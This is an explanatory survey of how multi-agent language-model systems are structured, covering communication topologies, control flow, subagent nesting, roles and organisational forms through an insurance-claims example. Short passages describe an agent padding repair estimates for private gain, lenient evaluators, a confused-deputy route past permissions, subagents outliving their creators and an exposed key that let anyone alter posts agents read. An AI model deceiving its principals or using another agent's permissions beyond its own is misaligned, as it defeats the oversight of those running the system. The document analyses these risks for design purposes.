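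Knowing a system's topology helps only a little in predicting its accuracy. Wu and colleagues ran several fixed topologies with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on nine benchmarks. The chain averaged 75.25%, the star 76.01%, the tree 76.68% and the complete graph 78.57%, compared with 74.22% for the model alone. A graph with random links scored highest, at 78.87%. All the topologies ran for three rounds but used different numbers of tokens, so the denser graphs may owe part of their advantage to extra computation. Kim and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that point because it holds the budget constant.

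### Where the graph is not enough

The insurer could connect intake and the three checks to one central component. That component might be an aggregator, a program that pastes the four outputs into one file, or an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Both systems have the same diagram if the arrows are left out: a star with four links and one cut vertex.

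The aggregator-only and orchestrated systems differ in the direction of their links. Kim and colleagues write the links of the first as {(aᵢ, a_agg)}, from each agent to the aggregator, and those of the second as {(a_orch, aᵢ)}, from the orchestrator to each agent. Taken literally, the second set means that the orchestrator cannot receive results, but Kim and colleagues describe findings as passing between it and the workers. The set appears to record who directs whom, which they call coordination and distinguish from communication, the passing of messages. A complete list of the orchestrated system's message links would contain eight, four in each direction.

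A complete list of the links between agents does not determine who decides which agents are called. In the earlier example of the two insurers, the adjacency matrix is the same whether a fixed program calls the four agents in turn or the centre chooses which to call and may skip one.

### Fixed, changing and learned topologies

The arrangements so far are all fixed, with the same links for every claim. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways a topology can change. Some systems build a graph for each task or query and keep it until they have an answer, while others change it between rounds of the same conversation.

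A topology can change without being learned. For example, the insurer could write a rule that brings in a second damage estimate agent for any claim above 20,000 dollars. A learned topology can also stay fixed. AFlow, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, searches for a good workflow once and then applies it to every query.

Many learning methods start from a dense graph and remove links or agents that seem to contribute little. Zhang and colleagues' RADAR instead starts from an empty graph and adds one agent at a time, along with its links. To limit redundancy it uses a measure called effective size. For an agent that receives from d others, the incoming part is

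φ = d − s/d

where s is the number of directed links between senders with the same role. In the claims system the decision writer has four senders with four different roles, so s = 0 and φ = 4. If it received only from three damage estimate agents that all sent to each other, there would be six such links, and φ = 3 − 6/3 = 1. By this measure the three estimators are worth one.

RADAR averaged 90.32% on six benchmarks, mostly with the older model gpt-4o-mini, against 88.57% for the next best method. Zhang and colleagues report its token use on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as 4.2 million in one place and 6.5 million in another. Both figures are well below the 11 million for AgentPrune, a method that removes links. RADAR's gain over a single agent shrinks with stronger models. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the gain was 5.12 percentage points with gpt-4o-mini but 1.35 with DeepSeek-R1,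 or about two of the 153 test questions.

Learning which links to keep is hard partly because a correct answer is weak evidence of which links helped. *Graph-GRPO* (2026) describes simple tasks on which sparse chains and dense graphs all earn the same reward for a right answer, so training reinforces useful and unnecessary links alike. It instead compares each graph's reward with the average for a group of graphs on the same task. If all of them succeed, none beats the average, and no link gets credit. The computation needed to search for a graph is another obstacle. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) criticizes most methods for searching from scratch for each query, and proposes learning a good starting graph that carries over from one domain to another.

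### A method that chooses links every round

*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTS, a method that redraws the communication graph after each round based on the task, each agent's role and what each agent has seen so far. ACTS trains only a small scheduling network and leaves the language model unchanged.

In the first round, every agent sends messages to every other agent. The scheduler then updates a list of numbers for each agent that summarises its role, history and current links. It uses these lists to compute a relevance score αᵢⱼ for each ordered pair of agents. The score from i to j may differ from the score from j to i. For example, the damage estimate may be more relevant to the fraud-check agent than the fraud score is to the damage-estimate agent.

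Each agent next picks the communication mode with the highest estimated value. It can switch off, work alone, send to all agents, receive from all agents, or use a selective mode, in which it sends to or receives from only the agents whose score is above average. Suppose the damage estimate agent has a score of 0.8 towards the fraud check and 0.2 towards the policy check. The average is 0.5, so in the selective sending mode it sends only to the fraud check. A link from i to j exists in the next round if i chooses to send to j or j chooses to receive from i. The output is a sequence of graphs, one per round. If most agents switch off, the run ends early, and a final component combines the answers.

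Training looks for the scheduling policy π that maximises the expected value of

w_task · R − w_tok · min(C/B, 1)

R is the task score, C is the total number of tokens over all rounds, B scales the token count, and the two weights set the trade-off between accuracy and token use. Since the whole team receives one reward, the scheduler also has to estimate how much each agent's choice contributed. It adds up the agents' estimated values, using weights that depend on which agents send messages to which others. These weights are never negative, so an agent that picks the best mode for itself never lowers the team's estimated value.

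Li, Yu and colleagues tested teams of three agents on nine benchmarks. They mainly compared ACTS with *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), an earlier method in which each agent also picks from a set of communication actions, in that case six, but without explicitly considering roles. ACTS raised average accuracy from 71.83% to 75.01% with gpt-oss-120b, using 15.42% fewer tokens, and from 63.24% to 69.43% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 13.84% fewer. When they replaced the learned choice of partners with fixed partners, accuracy with gpt-oss-120b fell to 72.50% and token use rose by about a third, which is fairly direct evidence that choosing partners helps.

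The benefit of ACTS depends on the task. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several documents, a single call to gpt-oss-120b scored 20% and ACTS scored 46.67%. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the scores were 42.4% and 43.2%, a difference of two questions. The scheduler seems to respond to this difference between tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agents chose to switch off 4.2% of the time on HotpotQA and 21.3% on the exam.

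All the multi-agent methods had the same team size and limit on rounds, but the single call used fewer tokens, so the gain over it was not measured at equal token use. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Li, Yu and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b alone solves 89.63% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while Wu and colleagues report 73.28% for the same model. This 16-point gap is larger than most of the gains either group attributes to a better topology.

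### Declared and realised graphs

The declared graph contains the links that a system's configuration permits. The realised graph contains the links that carried information affecting the result of a particular run. Suppose an insurance claims system with eight declared links handles a claim from a customer whose policy lapsed a year before the accident. The damage estimate and the fraud score still arrive, but the insurer would refuse the claim whatever they were. If the result is the decision itself, only two links carried information that affected it: intake to policy check, and policy check to decision writer.

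An agent can also receive a message and fail to act on it, which the declared graph does not show. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a team of agents that shared a pool of messages while building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

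One way to find the realised graph is to block a link and run the system again. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the contribution of a link e on a task x as

Δₑ = Q(x, G) − Q(x, G without e)

where Q is the score. They also measure whether the final answers vary more once the link is gone, over five runs of each version. A complete graph of five agents has 20 directed links, so a single question takes 105 runs. To avoid this cost in practice, they train a model on the results that predicts which links a new graph needs.

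Randomly removing between 5% and 80% of the links in graphs from G-Designer, an earlier learning method, lowered accuracy in most cases, but in a few it left accuracy unchanged or raised it. The learned graphs therefore contained links that the task didn't need, though removing links at random was a poor way to find them.

Blocking one link at a time can understate the importance of links that carry the same information. If the decision writer receives the accident date from both intake and the policy check, blocking either link alone may change nothing, even though the decision depends on the date. Li, He and colleagues also set negative contributions to zero because they are looking for links worth keeping, so a link that made the answer worse gets the same score as one that had no effect. Someone investigating a wrongly refused claim would need to tell these two apart.

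*MESA* tests a link between agents in two ways. The first test removes the link, and the second keeps it but replaces each message with filler that suits the sender's role and contains no information. The second test isolates the effect of the content, since the receiver still gets a message from the expected sender. *MESA* uses these tests to rank links for security monitoring and excludes any link whose message no agent reads before the outcome.

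Liu and colleagues' MAScope infers a system's topology when only its logs are available. It first replaces the agents' names with neutral labels, so that a name like "manager" can't influence the result. A language model then proposes relations between the agents, such as one controlling another or reading its output, and cites the log passage that supports each one. A rule-based program rejects proposals that the cited passage doesn't support, and a final step assigns the system to one of four types of topology. In a test on 851 logs, a model that diagnosed failures did almost as well with the inferred type (0.346, where 1 is perfect) as with the true one (0.350). The "true" type came from the declared graph, however, so the test shows that logs can reveal the intended design but provides less evidence about which messages affected the result.

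The realised graph may also contain undeclared links. For example, an old fraud flag in the archive can influence a later damage estimate. Li, He and colleagues' method selects only from the declared links, so it would not find this one. The insurer could check for it by hiding the flag and running the estimate again.

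## Control flow and who decides the next step

Control flow determines the order in which agents act. Even a complete record of which messages affected a result does not explain that order. The right to send messages lets an agent give another agent information, while the right to decide the next step lets it give another agent a turn, withhold one or end the run. In a simple chain, each message also starts the next agent, so diagrams often use one arrow to show both the message and which agent acts next.

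### Separate graphs for sending and deciding

*Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) presents a language from Oracle for describing an agent system once and running it in several software frameworks. A data-flow edge connects an output of one step to an input of another. A control-flow edge leads to a step that may come next, and the step that has just finished determines which of these edges the run follows. The language separates the two kinds of edge because branches and loops are hard to express with data flow alone.

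The order of steps can also change what an agent reads. Agent Spec lets several data-flow edges lead to the same input, and the value from the most recent step overwrites earlier ones. Suppose the insurer orders a second damage estimate on expensive claims, and both estimates feed the decision writer's repair-cost input. The estimator that runs last sets the figure in the letter, even though the data-flow edges are the same in either order.

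*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* defines a graph for control alone:

G = (A, E, s, T)

Here A is the set of agents, E is the set of pairs (u, v) in which u may activate v, s is the agent that starts, and T is the set of agents that may end the run. Each agent can activate at most three others. Information travels more widely than control, because each agent adds a summary of its work to a group chat and every later agent reads the whole chat. In the smallest team, a solver attempts a computing task, a tester checks the result and a summariser finishes. The summariser reads what the solver wrote, but (solver, summariser) is not in E. Only the tester can activate the summariser, and the tester can return the task to the solver instead. The tester chooses by writing the next agent's name in a tag, which a small program reads.

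### From fixed order to open bidding

A designer can settle the next step in advance or leave it to an agent at run time. The table lists eight patterns, roughly in order of how much they leave open. (Parallel work with a fixed list of agents leaves hardly more open than a pipeline.)

| Pattern | What triggers a step | What the next agent receives | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The previous step finishes | The previous step's output | The last step finishes |
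| Router | The router classifies the input | The original input, sometimes with a form that the router has filled in | The chosen specialist finishes |
| Parallel work with aggregation | The run starts, for all agents at once | The same input, or a separate part of it | The aggregator has combined the outputs |
| Evaluate and revise | A new draft or a rejection | The draft, or the evaluator's comments on it | The evaluator accepts, or the rounds run out |
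| Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator assigns a part | Instructions that the orchestrator writes | The orchestrator gives a final answer |
| Handoff | The active agent transfers the task | The conversation so far, whole or filtered | The agent then in control gives a final answer |
| Group discussion | A moderator or a fixed order picks the next speaker | The shared conversation | The moderator closes it, or the rounds run out |
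| Bidding | A manager awards the job | The announcement, then the award | The winner reports a result or a failure |

In a fixed pipeline, the agents still choose their own tools and searches within a step. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends the pipeline as the default when one agent cannot do the whole job reliably. The pipeline's typical weakness is that later agents cannot send work back to correct an early mistake. If the intake agent records 5 March instead of 3 May, the damage estimate agent may notice that the photographs date from May, but it cannot restart intake.

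Many developers choose this rigidity. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a shift towards systems in which developers fix the permitted transitions and models make local decisions. Such systems are easier to debug and can pause at a known point for a person's approval.

A router adds one decision at run time. AgentScope, a framework for building agent systems, distinguishes routers from supervisors. A router often makes a single model call or applies a rule, and it keeps no conversation history, whereas a supervisor decides within a continuing dialogue. Without a history, a router cannot later detect a wrong choice. If it labels a hail claim as theft, the theft specialist may wait for a police report that does not exist.

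Anthropic also describes a message bus, in which agents subscribe to types of event and a router delivers each event to its subscribers. A developer can add an agent without changing the existing connections. But if the router drops an event, the system doesn't crash, so processing of a claim may stop without anyone noticing.

Parallel work needs a rule for combining results, and Anthropic advises teams to choose it before they build the agents. The rule might be a majority vote, an average of confidence scores, or deference to the most specialised agent. Without a suitable rule, the typical failure is conflicting results that nobody can resolve. Suppose two estimators price the same car at 3,000 and 9,000 dollars because only one of them noticed a bent frame. An average of 6,000 is wrong whether or not the frame is bent. Steps that depend on each other also can't run in parallel. The insurer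 can run the policy check and the damage estimate together, but its fraud check has to wait for the estimate.

### Evaluators that rarely send work back

In an evaluate-and-revise loop, one agent produces a draft and another accepts it or returns it with comments. Nobody knows the number of rounds beforehand, so developers set a maximum and a fallback, such as passing the best draft to a person. Without a maximum, the evaluator may keep finding small faults long after the draft has stopped improving.

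An evaluator can also be too lenient. According to Anthropic, one told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. The insurer's evaluator could instead check that each letter cites the clause in the policy finding and that its amounts match the estimate.

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* recorded how often agents sent work back when they were allowed to. With OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, the three-agent team sent nothing back in 120 of 167 runs. A five-agent team added an approver that could return work to the solver or the tester, but it did so in only 19 of 257 runs. Both teams solved only about a third of their tasks, so the checking agents probably let many wrong solutions pass. The suggested cause is that later agents accept the way earlier ones framed the task, and the suggested remedy is to instruct checkers to look actively for faults.

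### Delegation returns control and a handoff does not

A minimal version of an orchestrator's loop is:

```
orchestrate(task):
    history = [task]
    repeat up to 20 times:
        step = orchestrator.decide(history)
        if step is a final answer:
            return step
        result = run(step.worker, step.instructions)
        add result to history
    return "unfinished, pass to a person"
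```

The worker's result goes into the orchestrator's history, and the orchestrator then decides what to do next, as a program continues after a subroutine returns. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a version called "magentic", in which the developer supplies a goal, a manager agent and specialists, and the manager decides how the team works.

The worker's view of the task depends heavily on its instructions. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, recommends that the instructions specify the objective, output, tools and boundaries. For a damage estimate, they might tell the worker to calculate the cost of repair rather than the car's loss in value, return an itemised list, use the price database, and leave the question of cover to another agent.

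Orchestrators typically fail by losing information between workers. In Anthropic's example of a code review, the security worker finds a flaw in how users log in. If the flaw also matters to the worker that reviews the code's architecture, the orchestrator has to recognise this and pass the finding on. After several such transfers, summaries often omit important details.

A handoff transfers the whole task to another agent:

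```
converse(task):
    active = intake
    history = [task]
    repeat up to 20 times:
        step = active.decide(history)
        if step is a final answer:
            return step
        if step is a handoff:
            active = step.target
        add step to history
    return "unfinished, pass to a person"
```

In the first program, the orchestrator decides every next step. In the second, the line "active = step.target" puts another agent in charge, and no line returns control to the first agent. Winikoff's comparison of messages to "goto" therefore fits a handoff better than it fits delegation.

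OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* treats control flow as a choice about which agent writes the final answer to the user. The specialist writes it after a handoff, but if a manager calls the specialist as a tool, the manager does. In OpenAI's sample code, a triage agent can hand off to a billing agent or a refund agent. Neither specialist has a handoff of its own, so neither can return the conversation to triage. A developer could add a handoff back, but the specialist would then decide whether to use it.

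The difference matters when the first agent still has duties to perform. Suppose the insurer's intake agent must confirm that the customer has read the privacy notice, but the customer first mentions a complaint about an earlier refusal. If the intake agent consults a complaints agent as a tool, it gets the answer back and can still ask about the notice. If it hands the customer over, the complaints agent will ask only if it has the same instruction. Another common fault is a loop in which two agents keep handing the case to each other, each treating it as the other's responsibility, until the run reaches its step limit.

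The two patterns also differ in whether agents can work at the same time. In the pattern that LangChain, another framework maker, calls subagents, all routing passes through the main agent, which can consult several specialists in parallel. LangChain notes that handoffs have to run one after another.

### Discussion and bidding

In a group discussion, all the agents contribute to a shared conversation, and control flow determines who speaks next. Microsoft (2025) assigns this decision to a manager agent, which moderates the conversation and involves a person when needed. A debate usually has a fixed order and a fixed number of rounds. The moderator can affect the outcome without adding any content. At the insurer, for example, a moderator that closes the discussion after the policy check and the damage estimate would prevent the fraud check from raising an objection.

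Discussions with no moderator and no limit may never finish. Anthropic describes this problem in systems whose agents coordinate through a shared store of findings. One agent writes a finding, a second follows up, the first responds, and the system keeps using tokens without getting closer to an answer. Possible remedies are a time budget, a rule that ends the discussion after several rounds without new findings, and an agent whose job is to judge whether the answer is sufficient.

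The contract net, which the computer scientist R. G. Smith published in 1980, allocates work by bidding. *Multi-Agent Systems* lists it among the mechanisms for coordinating agents. An agent with a job to assign acts as the manager and announces the job with a deadline for bids. Other agents decide whether to bid based on their abilities and workload. The manager awards the job to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back. The winner may also announce parts of the job for bidding, becoming a manager itself.

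Suppose the insurer asks for bids on a damage estimate. One agent offers to do it for 40 dollars in two days and another for 60 dollars on the same day. If each day of delay costs the insurer 30 dollars, the first bid costs 40 + 2 × 30 = 100 dollars and the second costs 60, so the second wins. The bidders and the manager share the right to decide, because the bidders choose whether to take part and the manager chooses among them. General Motors used the same idea when its paint booths bid for cars.

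Bidding can fail if no agent bids, or if one agent wins two jobs and has time for only one. The manager also has to rely on bidders' claims about themselves, which is risky with language-model agents that promise work they cannot do. An agent that bids a low price may also have a conflict of interest. The repair firm's agent, for example, could offer the estimate for free because the firm gains from a high repair bill.

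The main pattern lists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do not include bidding. Microsoft's five patterns are sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat and magentic. The closest equivalent on Anthropic's list is the agent team, whose members claim tasks from a shared queue. Each member takes the next task without being compared with other candidates, which saves the time spent on bids but may give a job to a poorly suited agent.

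### Agents that create agents

In the eight patterns, a developer can usually list the agents before the run, but this is impossible when an agent can create others. The set of agents A in the notation S = (A, E, C, Ω) is then determined during the run, so anyone assessing the system has to examine the rules for creating agents.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, limits how agents create other agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent (its term for a worker) can create more subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. Subagents in the lowest layer don't have the tool for creating more. By default, at most 20 subagents can run at once, but there is no limit on the total over a session. If the main agent created three subagents and each subagent above the lowest layer created three more, one request would produce 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 subagents.

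New agents also need permissions. Reid and colleagues argue that these should generally be a subset of the creator's, and that the organisation has to govern each new agent for as long as it exists. In Claude Code, a subagent inherits most of the main conversation's tools, and its definition can narrow them further. However, if the main conversation runs in a mode that approves file edits automatically, its subagents run in that mode too, even if their definitions specify a stricter one. A reviewer subagent without editing tools can also change files if it can run shell commands.

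Nesting can also change where a result goes. A subagent normally waits for the agents it has created. But when Claude Code runs without an interactive session, a background subagent may outlast the subagent that created it. Its result then goes to the main conversation instead of the subagent that assigned the task.

Agents created from one definition share its flaws. If the insurer's decision writer started twenty estimators with the same outdated price list, their figures might agree closely and all be wrong.

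Some agents mainly build other agents. One example is Conductor, an agent builder from the company Cresta that Anthropic featured in October 2026. When an agent built this way stays in service after the run that created it, someone has to own it, monitor it and eventually switch it off.

### How coding and research products divide work

The main agent in Claude Code writes code itself and uses subagents for side tasks, such as searching a large codebase. A subagent normally starts without the conversation history or the files the main agent has read. It works from a task message that the main agent writes, often along with the project's standing instructions, and returns only its final report. When a task needs more background, the main agent can start a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. Subagents run in the background by default, so the main agent keeps working in the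 meantime, unlike the orchestrator in the pseudocode, which waits.

*How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) orders four designs by how much control the main agent keeps over a subagent's life, from a subagent that works like a function call to agents that message each other directly. Agent teams are near the less controlled end. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani) describes teams in which a lead agent starts the members, a task list records which tasks depend on others, and a mailbox lets members message each other as well as the lead. Members keep their context from one task to the next, whereas a new subagent usually starts afresh. Because members work independently, two of them may make incompatible changes to the same file.

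In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini ran 16 agents on one shared codebase. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. At one stage, working in parallel didn't help because every agent hit the same bug while compiling the kernel. According to course slides from UT Austin, the controlling program then had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files and gave each agent a different subset to compile with the new compiler. The agents then saw different failures and could work on different bugs.

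Research products often use an orchestrator. LangChain's *Choosing the right multi agent architecture* cites Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 distributed work to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, each with its own context window. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a much larger team, 1,000 agents with a shared database, had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a few weeks earlier it had advised developers that moving subagents' work back into the main agent's loop can improve quality and lower costs.

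### Patterns in use in 2026

Most firms' own systems are much simpler. Reid and colleagues report that deliberately connected agents are rare outside coding tools. Some of the customer-facing systems they describe had several stages, typically a router that handed a query to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time. The specialist received the entire original context, sometimes with a structured form from the router, which left little room for misunderstanding. This control made the systems less flexible in solving problems.

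These findings rest on a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial services companies and startups that supply agents. Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for advice on industry practice, so the findings cannot be used to estimate what share of systems uses each pattern. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* similarly states that single agents handle most business workflows effectively. This advice is more credible because Anthropic earns money from token use and so has some commercial reason to recommend more agents.

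The accounts differ on which patterns are common. Anthropic concluded from work with dozens of teams that pipelines, parallel work and evaluate-and-revise loops cover the vast majority of production uses. Its list omits the router with a handoff that Reid and colleagues found in customer-facing systems. The difference may arise because Anthropic worked with teams building agents for many kinds of task, while Reid and colleagues describe a narrower group of services in which a wrong answer to a customer can damage a firm's reputation.

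## Roles, organisational forms and ownership

The same language model can serve as a router, a worker or an evaluator, depending on the role its developer gives it. Two systems with the same communication graph and control flow can still differ in what each agent is allowed to do, what goal it pursues and who is responsible for it.

### How a role is made

A developer defines a role by choosing an agent's instructions, tools, permissions and model. The instructions for the insurer's fraud-check agent might describe the signs of a staged accident and require a score with reasons. The agent's tools and permissions let it search the archive and hold a claim but not refuse one. Its model might be more capable and more expensive than the intake agent's, which mostly copies details into fields.

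Instructions are the least dependable part of an agent's role. An instruction such as "Do not contact the customer" works only if the model follows it, whereas withholding the email tool prevents the agent from emailing anyone. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may interpret an instruction differently from the person who wrote it, and may drift from its task as its context window fills. They suggest restating each agent's role for each task.

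An agent's permissions don't drift, but another agent can sometimes use them. In what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, an agent that lacks a permission persuades an agent that has it to act on its behalf. The claims system is safe from one version of this because no agent can send messages to intake, the only agent that may contact customers. If the insurer added a link so that the damage estimate agent could request better photographs, intake might ask the customer for anything the estimator requested, including bank details. The insurer could prevent this by limiting the new link to a form that lists missing photographs.

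Roles can also divide power. Reid and colleagues recommend borrowing a rule from human organisations that nobody should both start and approve an important action. For example, the decision writer drafts a payment decision and a human claims handler approves it.

Most developers assign roles before a run, but an orchestrator can also write them while it works. Older research treated assignment as a matching problem. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, describe systems that list each agent's capabilities and give it a subtask only if the list includes that type of work. One of these systems, STEAM, also records which combinations of roles a task needs. For the insurer such a rule might be

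policy check AND (estimator A OR estimator B)

If estimator A fails, estimator B can replace it and the team can still complete the task. If the policy check fails and no other agent can do its job, the team has to abandon the task.

### Identical and specialised agents

Agents are identical if they have the same instructions, tools, permissions and model. Developers use identical agents to share a heavy workload or to vote on one question. Specialised agents can't vote in this way because they answer different questions.

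The two arrangements have opposite effects on reliability. Suppose an agent judges correctly whether a car is a write-off 80% of the time. If three such agents made errors independently, their majority would be right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Suppose three specialists check an insurance claim for cover, damage and signs of fraud, and the claim comes out right only if all three are right. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they get 0.8³ = 51.2% of claims right. To get 80% of claims right, each would need to be right about 93% of the time. Specialisation therefore has to make each job considerably easier or provide some other benefit, such as separate permissions.

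The voting figure is the more doubtful of the two because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Agents that share a model but have different instructions are an intermediate case. Horling and Lesser recommend variety in roles and agent types as protection against failure. They observe that designers rarely treat this variety as a feature in its own right.

### Common, mixed and opposed goals

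A role usually includes a goal, and agents' goals may conflict. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems as cooperative, competitive or mixed-motive, using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do.

Agents with a common goal try to maximise one measure of joint success. Hao and colleagues' examples include MetaGPT, whose project manager, architect and developer agents all work to build the same program.

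Agents have opposed goals when one agent's gain is another's loss. The insurer might build a test agent that writes fake claims and scores a point whenever one gets past the fraud check. The fraud check scores a point whenever it stops one. The insurer owns both and benefits from the contest. Hao and colleagues similarly class debate systems as competitive, although the agents argue opposing views to improve a shared answer.

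Mixed goals are partly shared and partly private. Hao and colleagues write the payoff of such an agent as

u = α · v_self + (1 − α) · v_shared

where v_self is its private payoff, v_shared is the payoff of the whole group, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the private part. Suppose the repair firm's agent can report the true cost of a repair or pad it. An honest estimate gives the firm a private payoff of 300 and a shared payoff of 1,000. A padded one raises the private payoff to 900 but lowers the shared payoff to 600, because the insurer disputes the bill and the customer waits longer.

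- Honest: u = 300α + 1,000(1 − α) = 1,000 − 700α
- Padded: u = 900α + 600(1 − α) = 600 + 300α

The agent gains from padding once α exceeds 0.4. At α = 0.7, padding yields 810 and honesty 510, so a contract would need a penalty of more than 300 to make honesty the better choice. Choosing such payments is called mechanism design. The formula is less precise than it looks when the agent is a language model, because nobody sets α directly. The agent's balance between private and shared interests depends on its instructions and training, and a penalty affects its behaviour only if the firm instructs or trains it to take the penalty into account.

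### Nine organisational forms

Roles and goals describe individual agents, while an organisational form describes how authority is distributed among them and how they become members. Horling and Lesser surveyed nine basic forms from the preceding decades of research.

| Form | Who has authority | How members join | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | The agent at the top, or managers at several levels | A higher agent assigns them work or creates them | Splits large tasks, and each agent deals with few others | A failure or overload near the top affects everything below |
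| Holarchy | Each group decides how to do its work but answers to a larger group | A designer or a mediating agent groups them by function | Other agents can use a group without knowing how it works | Overall performance is hard to predict |
| Coalition | The members, sometimes through a leading agent | They agree to join because they expect to gain | Pooled resources and bargaining power | Forming the group may cost more than it brings in |
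| Team | All members, through a commitment to one goal | A designer or an agent matches their abilities to roles | Handles work too large for one agent and adapts to surprises | Needs a lot of communication |
| Congregation | Each member for itself | They move to a group that suits them and may leave | Shortens the search for partners | The best partner may be in another group |
| Society | Common rules, and institutions that enforce them | They accept the rules | Agents with different designs and goals can deal with each other | Agents need extra abilities to follow the rules and use the services |
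| Federation | A delegate that represents the group | They register their skills with the delegate | Matches requests to skills and translates between unlike agents | The delegate can become a bottleneck |
| Market | Each participant over its own bids; a seller or auctioneer over who wins | They meet the market's technical and trading rules | Allocates and prices scarce goods well | Bidders can collude, and bidding well can be complicated |
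| Matrix | Several managers at once | A manager assigns them to tasks that share their skills | Several tasks can use one scarce skill | Managers may give conflicting orders |

The shape of a hierarchy involves a trade-off. In one simulated network that tracked moving targets, the hierarchy could handle thousands of sensors. Shorter hierarchies gave more accurate results because the data passed through fewer rounds of merging, but taller ones greatly reduced the computation any one agent had to do.

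A holarchy is made up of holons. Each holon is both a whole with its own members and a part of something larger, like a department in a company. Its members give up some of their freedom to the group, but the group chooses its own methods. If a hierarchy leaves its lower levels enough freedom, the terms "hierarchy" and "holarchy" are almost interchangeable.

Coalitions, teams and congregations are all groups of peers, but they differ in purpose and lifespan. A coalition forms for a particular gain and then dissolves, as when buyers combine their orders to get a discount. Choosing the right members is difficult because any subset of the agents is a possible coalition. Five agents can form 31 coalitions, counting those with one member, and twenty can form more than a million.

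Team members put the common goal ahead of their own gains. In STEAM, an agent that wants to start a team task announces it and waits until every participant has committed. If a member later learns that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, it must tell the others before acting on that information. This prevents one agent from stopping while the rest carry on, but it takes extra messages and time.

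A congregation is a group of agents that, like a club, has no single task and may last for years. In a simulation of agents trading information, researchers split a fixed population into more and more congregations. As the groups shrank, agents found partners that suited them less well but spent less on dealing with each other. Total value was highest when the groups were of intermediate size.

Societies and markets are usually open to any agent that follows their rules. A society's rules can replace much negotiation. In one experiment, robots on a grid followed traffic laws that a program had computed in advance, so they avoided collisions without a central controller or negotiation at each step.

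The rules of a market can also encourage honesty. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. When agents bid for a job, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If three agents offer to estimate damage for 40, 55 and 60 dollars, the first wins and receives 55. Asking for 50 would have earned it nothing extra, and asking for 56 would have lost it the job, so it may as well state its true price. These rules don't stop rival bidders from agreeing beforehand to bid high.

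In a matrix organisation, an agent needs a way to rank its managers' demands. Horling and Lesser describe a sensor that could receive orders from three or more managers at once. It prioritised tracking a known target over scanning for new ones, and alternated between demands of equal priority. When these rules weren't enough, the managers negotiated directly.

### Which forms language-model systems use

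Horling and Lesser wrote long before language-model agents existed, so counterparts to their organisational forms have to be inferred from how authority and membership work in current systems. The hierarchy has the clearest counterpart, an orchestrator with workers. Claude Code's nested subagents form a hierarchy of several levels. They also resemble a holarchy when a subagent chooses its own methods and helpers and returns only a final report.

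A supervisor that calls specialists as tools acts as the broker in a federation, since the customer deals only with the supervisor. A router that hands the customer over to a specialist resembles what Horling and Lesser call recruiting, in which the delegate finds a suitable partner and then withdraws. They consider this a weaker form of federation because the two sides must then deal with each other directly.

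Many multi-agent systems are called teams, but they usually lack the explicit joint commitment that STEAM maintains. MetaGPT's agents have complementary roles and one goal, and the members of a Claude Code agent team share a task list and a mailbox. A shared list records that a task is unfinished, but it doesn't oblige an agent to warn the others if it discovers the task is pointless.

In markets, AI agents mostly act for only one side. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people still represent the suppliers. Automated systems bid against each other in advertising auctions within milliseconds, but they do not yet use language models.

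The closest thing to a society is probably Moltbook, a forum where agents post and humans may only read. The actuary James Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that it had more than 770,000 registered agents within days of its launch in January 2026 and more than 2.8 million by early March. It was open to newcomers, as a society should be, but its institutions were weak. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found an exposed database key that let anyone change the posts agents were reading. The AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents share an environment, provides better evidence of shared conventions. Its agents wrote public rules for contact with outside agents and revised them after seeing what caused difficulties.

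Coalitions and congregations have no clear counterpart in language-model systems. Both depend on agents deciding for themselves whether membership is worthwhile, whereas most language-model agents are in a system because a developer or orchestrator started them there. Public registries help agents find partners, as congregations do, but they are directories rather than groups with limited membership.

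The matrix form is also mostly missing, for a different reason. Reid and colleagues note that developers train language models mainly to work with one user at a time. An office assistant that serves several employees has, in a sense, several managers, and it may reveal one employee's information to another, which is a more basic problem than ranking their requests.

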